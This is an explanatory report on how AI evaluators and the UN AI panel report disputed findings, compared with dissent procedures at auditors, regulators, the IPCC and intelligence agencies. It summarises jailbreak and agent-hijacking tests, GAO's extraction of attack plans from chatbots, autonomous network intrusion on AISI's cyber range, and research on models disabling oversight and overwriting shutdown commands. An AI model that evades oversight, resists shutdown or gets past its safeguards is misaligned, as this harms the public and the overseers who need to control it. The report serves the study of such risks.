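In May 2025, before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that a separate advisory council review the panel's annual report and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Footnotes can record an objection to a particular claim without changing the claim. Governments might use them to cast doubt on findings they dislike, so the panel would need to require reasons for objections.

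Disclaimers also tend to get lost when other people repeat the findings. The press release that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued with the Preliminary Report doesn't mention that members need not endorse every point. It quotes a UN under-secretary-general, Amandeep Singh Gill, calling the report's account of unequal benefits "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Verified" is too strong, because the panel had synthesised existing research in a few months and hadn't yet begun its wider consultation with outside experts.

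### The definition of AI and the panel's funders

Critics have also objected to the report's definition of AI systems, which few readers would think of as a contested claim. The panel defines them as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and that people have designed to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design, but the UN panel left it out again, along with any mention of objectives. In Salvaggio's view, a definition that doesn't mention developers will lead to policies that overlook their responsibility.

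The comparison of wording is convincing, but the predicted effect on policy is less so. Elsewhere in the report, the panel describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", and Salvaggio quotes another passage that blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. Bengio also said at the launch, two weeks before the criticism appeared, that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". A government might miss this if it read only the definition and not the rest of the report.

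Salvaggio also traces the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk. The report doesn't show who drafted the definition, which alternatives the members considered or whether any of them objected, so outsiders can't tell whether Salvaggio is right.

The same lack of detail makes it hard to assess complaints about the panel's funding. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues object that the report omits the amounts and conditions of the donations and the members' individual interests, though they stress that this is not evidence of capture. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) goes further and reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that any of the panel's findings are wrong.

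Ressa had described the panel's safeguards to the General Assembly in June. Members must keep their disclosures of interests up to date, and the panel limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents. Members discuss concerns about undue influence openly "among the panel". This may work well inside the panel, but it doesn't help a reader judge a claim about a company that employs a member.

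Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab. The Preliminary Report gives only their names and countries, whereas the International AI Safety Report gives an affiliation for each writer and senior adviser.

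Notes at the end of Tucker and colleagues' article state that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses more about the critics' interests than the Preliminary Report does about those of the panel's members.

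## How do government testing institutes report contested results?

Readers of a synthesis report can look up the research behind it, but the evaluator is often the only source for the results in a test report. An outsider who doubts a result therefore needs the evaluator to explain which models it tested, how it tested them and what went wrong. The American and British institutes have done this very unevenly.

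### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the US centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. The centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built by the centre with universities and federal agencies.

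The main conclusion was that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, though downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown almost elevenfold since January 2025. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". That could mean over 20% more than V3.1's total or a lead of over 20 percentage points. If V3.1 solved 50 tasks out of 100, the American model would have solved over 60 in the first case and over 70 in the second.

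NIST reports one of its two security results more clearly than the other. When testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also tested hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert an AI agent from the user's task. For this test, NIST reports only that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow the malicious instructions. That ratio would fit rates of 12% and 1%, but also 96% and 8%, and a company thinking of using the model would want to know the actual rates.

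NIST's cost finding doesn't support the heading above it, that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American models. NIST reports only that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's V3.1, on average, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The release gives no cost figures for the other three American models, so DeepSeek might be cheaper than one of them.

A finding about propaganda depends more on judgement. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Someone had to choose the narratives and decide which were inaccurate, and a historian of China might disagree about some of them. In December 2025, NIST published a later evaluation with a larger set of questions and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. Without that warning, a reader could easily think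 the models had changed when only the questions had.

The release on DeepSeek has no such warnings, apart from mentioning that the hijacking took place in a simulated environment. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the evaluators did caution that their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. This is a second-hand account from a trade site, but if it is right, the caution should have been in the release, because many people will have read nothing else.

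The release does include a statement by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, that goes well beyond the findings. The centre had concluded that the models' shortcomings "may pose" a risk to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick said that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He treated a possible risk as a definite one and generalised from three models by a single Chinese company to all foreign AI, including French and Canadian models that the centre didn't test. An expert could agree with every number in the evaluation and still reject Lutnick's statement, so labelling the whole evaluation "disputed" would wrongly cast doubt on the centre's results.

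The release quotes the Commerce Secretary but nobody from DeepSeek, and it mentions no outside expert who rejected a finding. Readers can't tell whether there were no objections or the centre left them out. NIST updated the page on 20 November 2025 but doesn't list the changes there, so readers also can't tell whether the update answered a serious objection or only corrected a spelling mistake.

Government auditors commonly print a reply from the body they have audited, and an evaluator could do this in a paragraph. CAISI has since made smaller improvements. It lists Z.ai's own test results among the sources for its 2026 assessment of the company's GLM-5.2, though this does not give the company a chance to respond. According to NIST, it also tested DeepSeek V4 partly on unpublished tasks, which helps to answer the complaint that a model had already seen the questions.

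### A test with a mistake in it

AISI has been much more open about the weak points of a test it reported on 1 December 2026. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent has to attack from start to finish without human help. This range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that AISI had planted for the models to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

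OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still fail sometimes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in 12 independent runs in a row about one time in 20, since 0.78^12 is roughly 0.05. The true rate is therefore probably between 78% and 100%, and more runs would narrow that range.

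But more runs could not correct AISI's mistake in the range itself. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started from the position of an attacker who already had a foothold, which AISI calls "assumed compromise". The design review might not have caught this, because a network with a sound design can still be set up incorrectly.

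The error mainly weakens the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into such a network from outside. It has much less effect on the claim that the model can take over a well-protected network once it has a foothold. The comparison between models probably also holds. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the head start alone can't explain the newer models' success.

AISI also concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model, the top tier for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. One criterion for that tier is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. It is debatable whether an attack that starts from a foothold is "end-to-end", or whether a network with this error was "hardened". AISI and OpenAI agree on the rating, so any challenge would have to come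 from an outside expert. Thesis9 reports that AISI's next version of the range will test a start outside the network separately from a start with a foothold, which should settle much of the question.

### Stated limits and recorded disputes

The configuration error is one of many limits that AISI disclosed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists others. The models' safeguards were off. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. Its software lacked the latest updates, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also acknowledged in an earlier post that its ranges had no active defenders.

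When evaluators state a limit, readers can see how far the claim goes. A dispute begins when a qualified person rejects the claim even within that limit. Everyone can agree that Zero Energy had no security team, but experts could disagree about what that absence means for the result.

| What AISI disclosed | What the test therefore can't show | What an expert could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No security team watched the network | That the models could avoid detection or cause lasting harm in a defended company | Whether automated protection is enough to call a network "hardened" |
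| An error gave the models extra access at the start | That they could break in from outside | Whether the result still supports the "Critical" rating |
| The models' safeguards were off | That a member of the public could do the same | Whether the safeguards would stop a determined user |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | How the models would do on a typical company's network | Whether a small network is easier to attack, because there is less to explore, or harder, because there are fewer ways in |

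The entries in the left-hand column are limits, not objections. An evaluator could list ten pages of them without telling readers whether any expert rejected the main conclusion. Stating limits does prevent some disputes, since critics have no reason to attack a claim that the evaluator has already given up. But a long list can hide the item that matters most. Here, the configuration error matters far more than the missing software updates, because many real companies are a few months behind on updates.

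AISI also says its results may understate what the model can do. It describes them as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human partner might improve them. Experts could therefore dispute the report for understating the danger as easily as for exaggerating it.

Press headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, rather than the median run, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Some coverage also contrasted five hours for the model with five months for humans. Thesis9 rightly rejects this comparison because the humans spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it.

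### What the NCSC inferred

The NCSC published its view of what the result meant for real organisations on the same day, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The text is more cautious than the title. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC warned readers not to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Yet it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. It added that such attacks would probably be detectable.

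The inference about weaker networks is reasonable. A model that can take over a well-protected network should usually be able to take over a badly protected one more easily, although real networks are often bigger and messier than Zero Energy. The claim about detection can't come from this test, because nobody was trying to detect anything. The NCSC deals with real attacks and may have good grounds for the claim, but a reader would be wrong to assume that AISI tested detection.

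The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027, because they trail the best models by four to six months. At that pace, they would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and May 2027, so the forecast leaves plenty of room for delay. However, when AISI measured how far open models were behind, it cautioned that the result did not predict whether they would match more recent jumps in ability. One of those jumps came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier AISI range called The Last Ones. An expert could accept AISI's measurement and still cite its caution to dispute the NCSC's forecast. KBY Technologies describes the forecast without mentioning that caution.

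A security manager acting on the NCSC's advice needs these inferences kept separate. The advice to remove unnecessary systems from the internet makes sense even if the forecast is off by a year, but a plan that relies on noticing the attack depends on the part AISI didn't test.

### Doubts about "scheming"

Staff at a testing institute can also dispute claims outside their test reports. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025), twelve researchers at AISI argue that most research on whether AI systems are "scheming" is not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a system's developers don't want. The researchers compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

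Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such stories convinced many people, but researchers rarely asked how often an impressive combination would turn up by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. The recordings showed that Nim's trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was just repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published these results, funders withdrew.

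Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming: striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and language that attributes human motives to a machine. They also distinguish capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave a model a goal such as making public transport more efficient and told it that "nothing else matters". The model then learned that its developers wanted something different and that it could pursue its original goal by disabling an oversight mechanism, which it sometimes did. The researchers called this scheming. A simpler explanation is that the model was following an emphatic instruction. The experiment is good evidence that the model can disable oversight, but much weaker evidence that it would do so without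 the instruction.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a model's written reasoning. Some treat it as a record of what the model is thinking and quote incriminating passages as evidence. But in tests where researchers gave a model a hint that changed its answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. If the reasoning so often omits what influenced an answer, incriminating passages in it are also weaker evidence than they appear.

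A defender of the research could reply that one genuine example shows that a system can do something, so anecdotes are more useful for claims about capability than about propensity. Obedience also doesn't explain every result. Summerfield and colleagues describe a test in which models sometimes overwrote a command to shut themselves down, even after researchers told them not to. They accept that scheming is possible in theory, since training can reward the wrong goals and the training data is full of human deceit. They say they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

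Their criticism covers experiments up to mid-2025. It doesn't automatically apply to later evidence, such as the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because no researcher had written that break-in as a test scenario.

The paper names the people who object, quotes the claims they reject and gives their grounds, most of which concern interpretation. Neither institute's account of its own tests does this. Because the paper is signed, staff can disagree in public without AISI having to adopt an official position on scheming. Its weakness is that it is separate from the work it criticises, so a minister briefed on one of the original experiments has no reason to come across it.

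The paper's advice also applies to AISI's own reports. According to Zorz, AISI wrote that the models in the Zero Energy test "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI counted the 12 successes and had an older model's failures for comparison, but its description of how the models worked presumably comes from people reading the logs. That description may well be accurate, but it uses the kind of language AISI's own researchers warned about. AISI could check it by asking several people to classify steps in the logs without knowing which model produced them, then reporting how often they agreed.

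### When an institute stops publishing

Outsiders could examine all of this work because the institutes had published it. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the American centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the news agency that the centre's officials now answer informally to a White House office, even though the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

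The stop does seem to have been sudden. The centre finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, according to CAISI, and must have published the full assessment after 17 July, because it cites Z.ai's market value as of that date. The centre has still released the draft guide to measuring uplift under its new name, but a guide only covers how to test a model, and outsiders also need to see the results.

Nobody has shown why the reports stopped. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre may also be short of staff. According to ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The White House did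 not respond to specific questions about the centre. None of this is evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell without published reports.

Publication also lets readers check what politicians say. Anyone can compare Lutnick's statement about foreign AI with the evaluation of DeepSeek and see how much stronger the statement is. If the centre had sent its results only to the White House, the public might have had nothing to compare the statement with. Publication also helps outside experts find mistakes. If AISI had kept its report private and told ministers only that GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 times out of 12, no outside expert could have asked where the model started.

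Secrecy can also make a result look less disputed than it should. Outside experts can't object to a result they haven't seen, so an official could truthfully tell a minister that none of them has disputed it. People inside the institute who do object may have to speak anonymously. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press understandably withheld their names to protect current staff from repercussions, but this means readers can't judge how well placed they were to know.

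An evaluator sometimes has good reasons to withhold material. A detailed account of a successful cyberattack could help criminals, and publishing test questions can spoil a test for later models. Those reasons don't apply to the number of runs, the success rate, the known errors or the list of things the test didn't measure. To have the sensitive parts reviewed, an evaluator could show the full report to a few outside experts with security clearance. It could then publish how many rejected the main conclusion, and which step in the argument they rejected, without revealing how the attack worked.

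## What rules do other official bodies follow when experts dissent?

Former officials of the American testing centre complained anonymously to a news agency. Some other official bodies have better ways to handle objections. Government auditors must print the views of the organisation they audited, and an engineer at the US nuclear regulator can make the agency formally review a decision. But each rule protects a particular kind of objector, so a rule that lets a company publish a response of several pages may not cover an outside scientist at all.

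### The audited organisation's reply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, also writes the rules for audits of federal programmes. Many other auditors, some outside the United States, follow them voluntarily. The current edition is *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). Its ninth chapter, *Reporting Standards for Performance Audits*, covers audits of how well an organisation or programme works, rather than whether its accounts are right.

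Auditors must ask the responsible officials for their views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, which in practice means sending them a draft. The next step depends on the answer:

- If the officials reply in writing, the auditors print the reply or a summary of it. If they reply only in conversation, the auditors write a summary and let the officials check it first.
- If the reply contradicts the draft, the auditors have to evaluate it. They revise the report if the objection is valid and well supported. If they still disagree, they explain why in the report.
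- If no reply comes within a reasonable time, the auditors publish anyway and state that they received no comments.

The standards use "should" for these duties, but define it as an obligation that auditors can set aside only in rare circumstances.

In an audit of federal guidance on AI and privacy, GAO recorded that it had sent a draft to the White House budget office, which provided no comments, so readers know the office had a chance to respond. The American press release on DeepSeek leaves unclear whether anyone asked the company for its view. Asking would not have delayed the release much, since GAO usually gives agencies between a week and a month to comment.

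### Four AI companies answer an audit

GAO followed much the same procedure with AI companies in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released in November 2026. Investigators had secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that spring. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tried to get help planning it. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, but each platform still produced, in under 12 hours, information that GAO judged feasible. GAO labels the platforms A to D in the report and does not reveal which is which.

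All four companies commented, and GAO printed their comments as appendices. Anthropic's appendix fills six pages, OpenAI's four, Google's three and SpaceXAI's one. The body of the report also has a section headed "Third Party Views and Our Evaluation".

None of the companies seems to have rejected the main finding outright. Anthropic conceded that persistent testers can extract harmful answers from AI models but said it could not verify GAO's findings, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said their products had improved since the test, according to *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (FedScoop, 2026).

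FedScoop adds that Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models. The test's design supports that objection, because GAO tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and no platform faced both scenarios. If platform A gave more detail than platform D, the cause could be the model, the scenario or luck. The objection doesn't affect the finding that all four platforms gave feasible information.

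OpenAI objected that, of 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed, three (less than 1%) fell short of its current policy, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026). GAO's Kevin Walsh described a similar conversation about more than 300 prompts with a company he didn't name. Its representatives told him that a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators had still got the information they were after.

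Both sides could be right about the numbers. A company that grades each answer separately measures how often its model gives a bad one, while GAO wanted to know whether a person could get a usable plan. GAO's question is better for someone worried about attacks, because a few bad answers may be enough to produce such a plan. OpenAI's count is still worth printing, since it would help an engineer find which answers went wrong.

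GAO's response to the companies' promises is weaker. Walsh told reporters that the companies had assured GAO they were working on the problem, but that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous. The test took place in the spring, and the companies had changed their products by the time GAO published, so neither the test nor the companies' assurances show whether the platforms would refuse now. Repeating the four tests in October would have given better evidence than Walsh's statement or the companies' assurances.

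It is also unclear why OpenAI could check its model's answers when Anthropic said it could not verify the findings. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. A right to comment is much less useful to a company that can't see the evidence, so an evaluator that adopts this rule should send each company the records of its own model along with the draft.

The auditing rule has two larger gaps. The auditors decide whether an objection to their work is valid, although they must give their reasons publicly. The rule also covers only objections from the organisation being audited. GAO's web page for the audit says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it into plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". None of the four tests measured how long the same investigators would have needed without AI. A researcher who studies uplift might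 reasonably dispute that comparison, but GAO has no duty to seek or publish such a researcher's views.

### Employees who disagree with their agency

Employees and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position under Management Directive 10.159, usually after trying to settle the matter informally. A panel of three people, one of whom the employee helps to choose, then reviews the case. The panelists should ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command and have expertise in the issue, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. A senior manager, normally the head of the office or region, reads the panel's report and must give the employee a decision. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal, in most cases to the agency's executive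 director for operations.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to argue that the plant should shut down. Peck thought the owner hadn't shown that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults, as the plant's licence required. The panel disagreed, and the executive director rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014. Peck did get a technical answer from people who had to engage with the argument. But the public first heard of the objection from the Associated Press, because the dissent went into a case file and not into any safety report. The agency can publish such files once a case is closed.

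A second NRC procedure, called non-concurrence, comes earlier. An employee asked to approve a draft can refuse and explain why in writing, and the managers responsible for the document must respond before issuing it. This suits test reports better because the writers can still change the text when they receive the objection.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar channel for AI. The proposal imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks) and considers how to make the project safer. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes reporting channels, which make leaders aware of a concern but hardly oblige them to act, from resolution channels, which are meant to settle it. The paper recommends resolution channels because the most serious dissents in such a project would probably be technical. Internal auditors could sit on the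 panels, and both employees and contractors could file dissents.

Most agencies forbid retaliation, but fear of it has often stopped people from using existing dissent channels. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore borrows another feature of the NRC's process, a surrogate who represents dissenters so that they can stay anonymous. Legal protection is weak. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, calls it "untested" whether the law protects people who use a dissent channel. Federal contractors have some protection if they report a "substantial and specific danger", but AI dangers may be hard to specify in advance. One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse cites would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

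No AI project has tried this design, and it would be harder to run at a small testing institute than at a large regulator. If five people ran a test, a surrogate couldn't do much to hide which of them objected. The institute might also have nobody outside the team who understood the test well enough to review the complaint. It could borrow reviewers from another country's institute, at least for tests that don't involve secret material.

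### Committee members who won't endorse everything

The NRC also takes advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established. The committee writes letters to the commission about the safety of particular reactors and rules. A member who disagrees with part of a letter can attach signed "additional comments", so the commissioners read the objection in the same document as the majority's advice. The agency's staff usually reply to the committee in writing.

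A member of the reactor committee can object to one paragraph of a letter without holding up the letter, whereas members of the UN panel on AI gave the whole report a "go" or a "no-go".

Committees of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, aim for consensus, but a member who can't accept part of a report may write a dissenting statement, which usually appears as an appendix. In the Academies' 2002 report on fuel economy, *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards*, most of the committee concluded that making cars smaller and lighter had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued in an appendix that the evidence didn't support such a confident conclusion. They didn't reject the rest of the report, so readers interested only in fuel technology could ignore the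 dispute.

The Academies also handle reviewers more carefully than the International AI Safety Report does. Their reports name the reviewers but state that they were not asked to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final draft. An AI report could easily include the same statement.

The European Union has a scientific panel under the AI Act, its main law on AI. The panel advises the officials who enforce the rules on general-purpose models and can alert them to a model that may pose a serious risk. The Act doesn't mention minority views and leaves the panel's working arrangements to the European Commission. If the panel follows the Commission's standard rules for expert groups, members who vote against an opinion or abstain can have a summary of their reasons annexed to it, but no one has to respond to those reasons.

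That may be acceptable for a considered opinion, but officials might have to act on an alert about a dangerous model within days. They would need to know at once whether the dissenting members doubted that the model could do what the alert described or only thought the response was premature.

### Rating agreement across a whole field

Hundreds of scientists write each assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and signed dissents from all of them would be too long to read. The scientists instead rate how far experts agree, following the 2010 *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report on Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues.

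Authors rate both the evidence for each key finding and the level of agreement on it. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement across the scientific community, not just among the people writing the chapter, as low, medium or high. Confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high", increases with both ratings, but no formula converts them into a level of confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report only the two ratings.

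For example, the finding that users can get leading chatbots to give harmful answers despite their safeguards belongs in the cell for medium evidence and high agreement. The evidence includes GAO's four tests and the American centre's tests, in which jailbreaks sometimes worked even on American models. These tests were independent and used different methods, but GAO's sample was tiny, so "medium evidence" seems fair. Agreement is high, and even Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to deny the finding, accepts that a determined tester can succeed.

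The further claim that chatbots make terrorist attacks more likely needs its own rating. Under the guidance, authors should separately evaluate any finding that depends on another one, so the high agreement about safeguards would not count as support for the claim about terrorism. Experts might agree much less about that claim, because it also depends on who wants to carry out an attack and what other obstacles they face.

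The grid clearly distinguishes a dispute from a lack of evidence. A single small trial that everyone accepts would count as limited evidence with high agreement, while three large trials that half the profession rejects would count as robust evidence with low agreement. But if only one virologist in a hundred rejected those three trials, agreement would still be high, however good the virologist's reasons were, so the grid can't replace a record of individual objections.

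It also doesn't prevent a group from agreeing too readily. The guidance warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. One remedy it suggests is for each author to write down a judgement before the discussion starts. Authors can also reach agreement by leaving out what they can't agree on, as they did in 2007 with part of future sea-level rise.

The IPCC has separate rules for objections. Reports must describe differing scientific views, especially when they matter to policy. Review editors, who are independent of the authors, check that the text reflects genuine controversies. The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments along with the authors' replies, so an outsider can see whether the authors overruled an objection and why. The archive isn't much use to a busy minister, though, because it is so large. The IPCC received 78,007 comments on its 2021 report on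 the physical science of climate change.

Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a government can ask the IPCC to record its differing view. The IPCC records scientific objections in the scientific document concerned, and objections about policy or procedure in the record of the meeting. AI assessments could separate objections in the same way, so that a government's complaint about regulation doesn't appear beside a test score as though it were a technical objection.

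### Likelihood, confidence and divided agencies

American intelligence analysts work under a directive known as ICD 203, *Analytic Standards*. Congress had demanded such standards in 2004, after the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The current version dates from 2015 and assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood. The IPCC does this too, but with different ranges:

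| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". A reader who doesn't know which scale the writers used could think that two experts disagree when they don't. Wording can also hide disagreement. The British cyber agency said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that new models could compromise some company networks. "Possible" isn't on either scale, so two experts could both accept the sentence while one had 10% in mind and the other 70%.

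ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with a single unreliable source might also put the chance of an event at 50%, but with low confidence. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Under the directive, analysts should also explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, which new information would change it.

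Under the directive, analysts should fully consider significant differences of judgement, such as those between two agencies, and bring them to the attention of the assessment's readers. The directive doesn't require the majority to answer the minority's argument.

In August 2021, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a summary of US intelligence agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged, with low confidence, that people first caught the virus through natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency judged, with moderate confidence, that the first human infection came from a laboratory incident. Analysts at three others couldn't settle on either explanation without more information. The summary attributed much of the disagreement to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports and scientific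 papers.

It didn't name the agencies, so readers couldn't judge their expertise. Readers did learn how many agencies were on each side, how confident each side was and roughly why they differed. The UN panel's passage on elections gave none of this information.

Counting how many agencies hold each view can mislead when most of them rely on the same source, because four agencies that agree may have only one piece of evidence between them. The same could happen with AI if several institutes appeared to confirm each other but were all repeating a company's own test results.

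### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who can object | Where the objection appears | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government auditing standards | The audited organisation | In the audit report, in full or in summary | The auditors, in the same report, if they reject it |
| NRC differing professional opinions | Employees and contractors | In a case file, which the agency may publish | A senior manager, after review by a three-person panel |
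| Reactor safeguards committee's additional comments | Any member | Attached to the committee's letter | Staff usually reply to the letter, but the member has no separate right to an answer |
| National Academies' dissenting statements | Any committee member | In the report, usually as an appendix | Nobody |
| EU scientific panel on AI, if it follows the Commission's standard rules | Members who vote against an opinion or abstain | In an annex to the opinion | Nobody |
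| IPCC review and approval | Expert reviewers and governments | In a public archive of comments, the scientific document or the record of the meeting | The authors, for reviewers' comments |
| ICD 203 | Intelligence agencies, when their judgements differ significantly | Wherever it will reach the assessment's readers | Nobody, though analysts must consider the difference |

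## What has happened when dissent was dropped or softened?

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Their classified estimate included objections from three organisations, but the public version released three days later left most of them out. The estimate later led Congress to demand better standards for intelligence analysts. In 2007, the IPCC published a range for future sea-level rise that left out a process its authors couldn't agree on. A patient reader could have found the problem in either full text, but the summaries presented firmer conclusions than the experts had reached.

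### Three objections to the Iraq estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies. In September 2002, during the debate about going to war, senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies wrote it in three weeks instead of the usual months. The government later declassified the estimate's summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The public white paper is the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

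| Claim in the classified summary | Who objected | Where the objection appeared | Treatment in the white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
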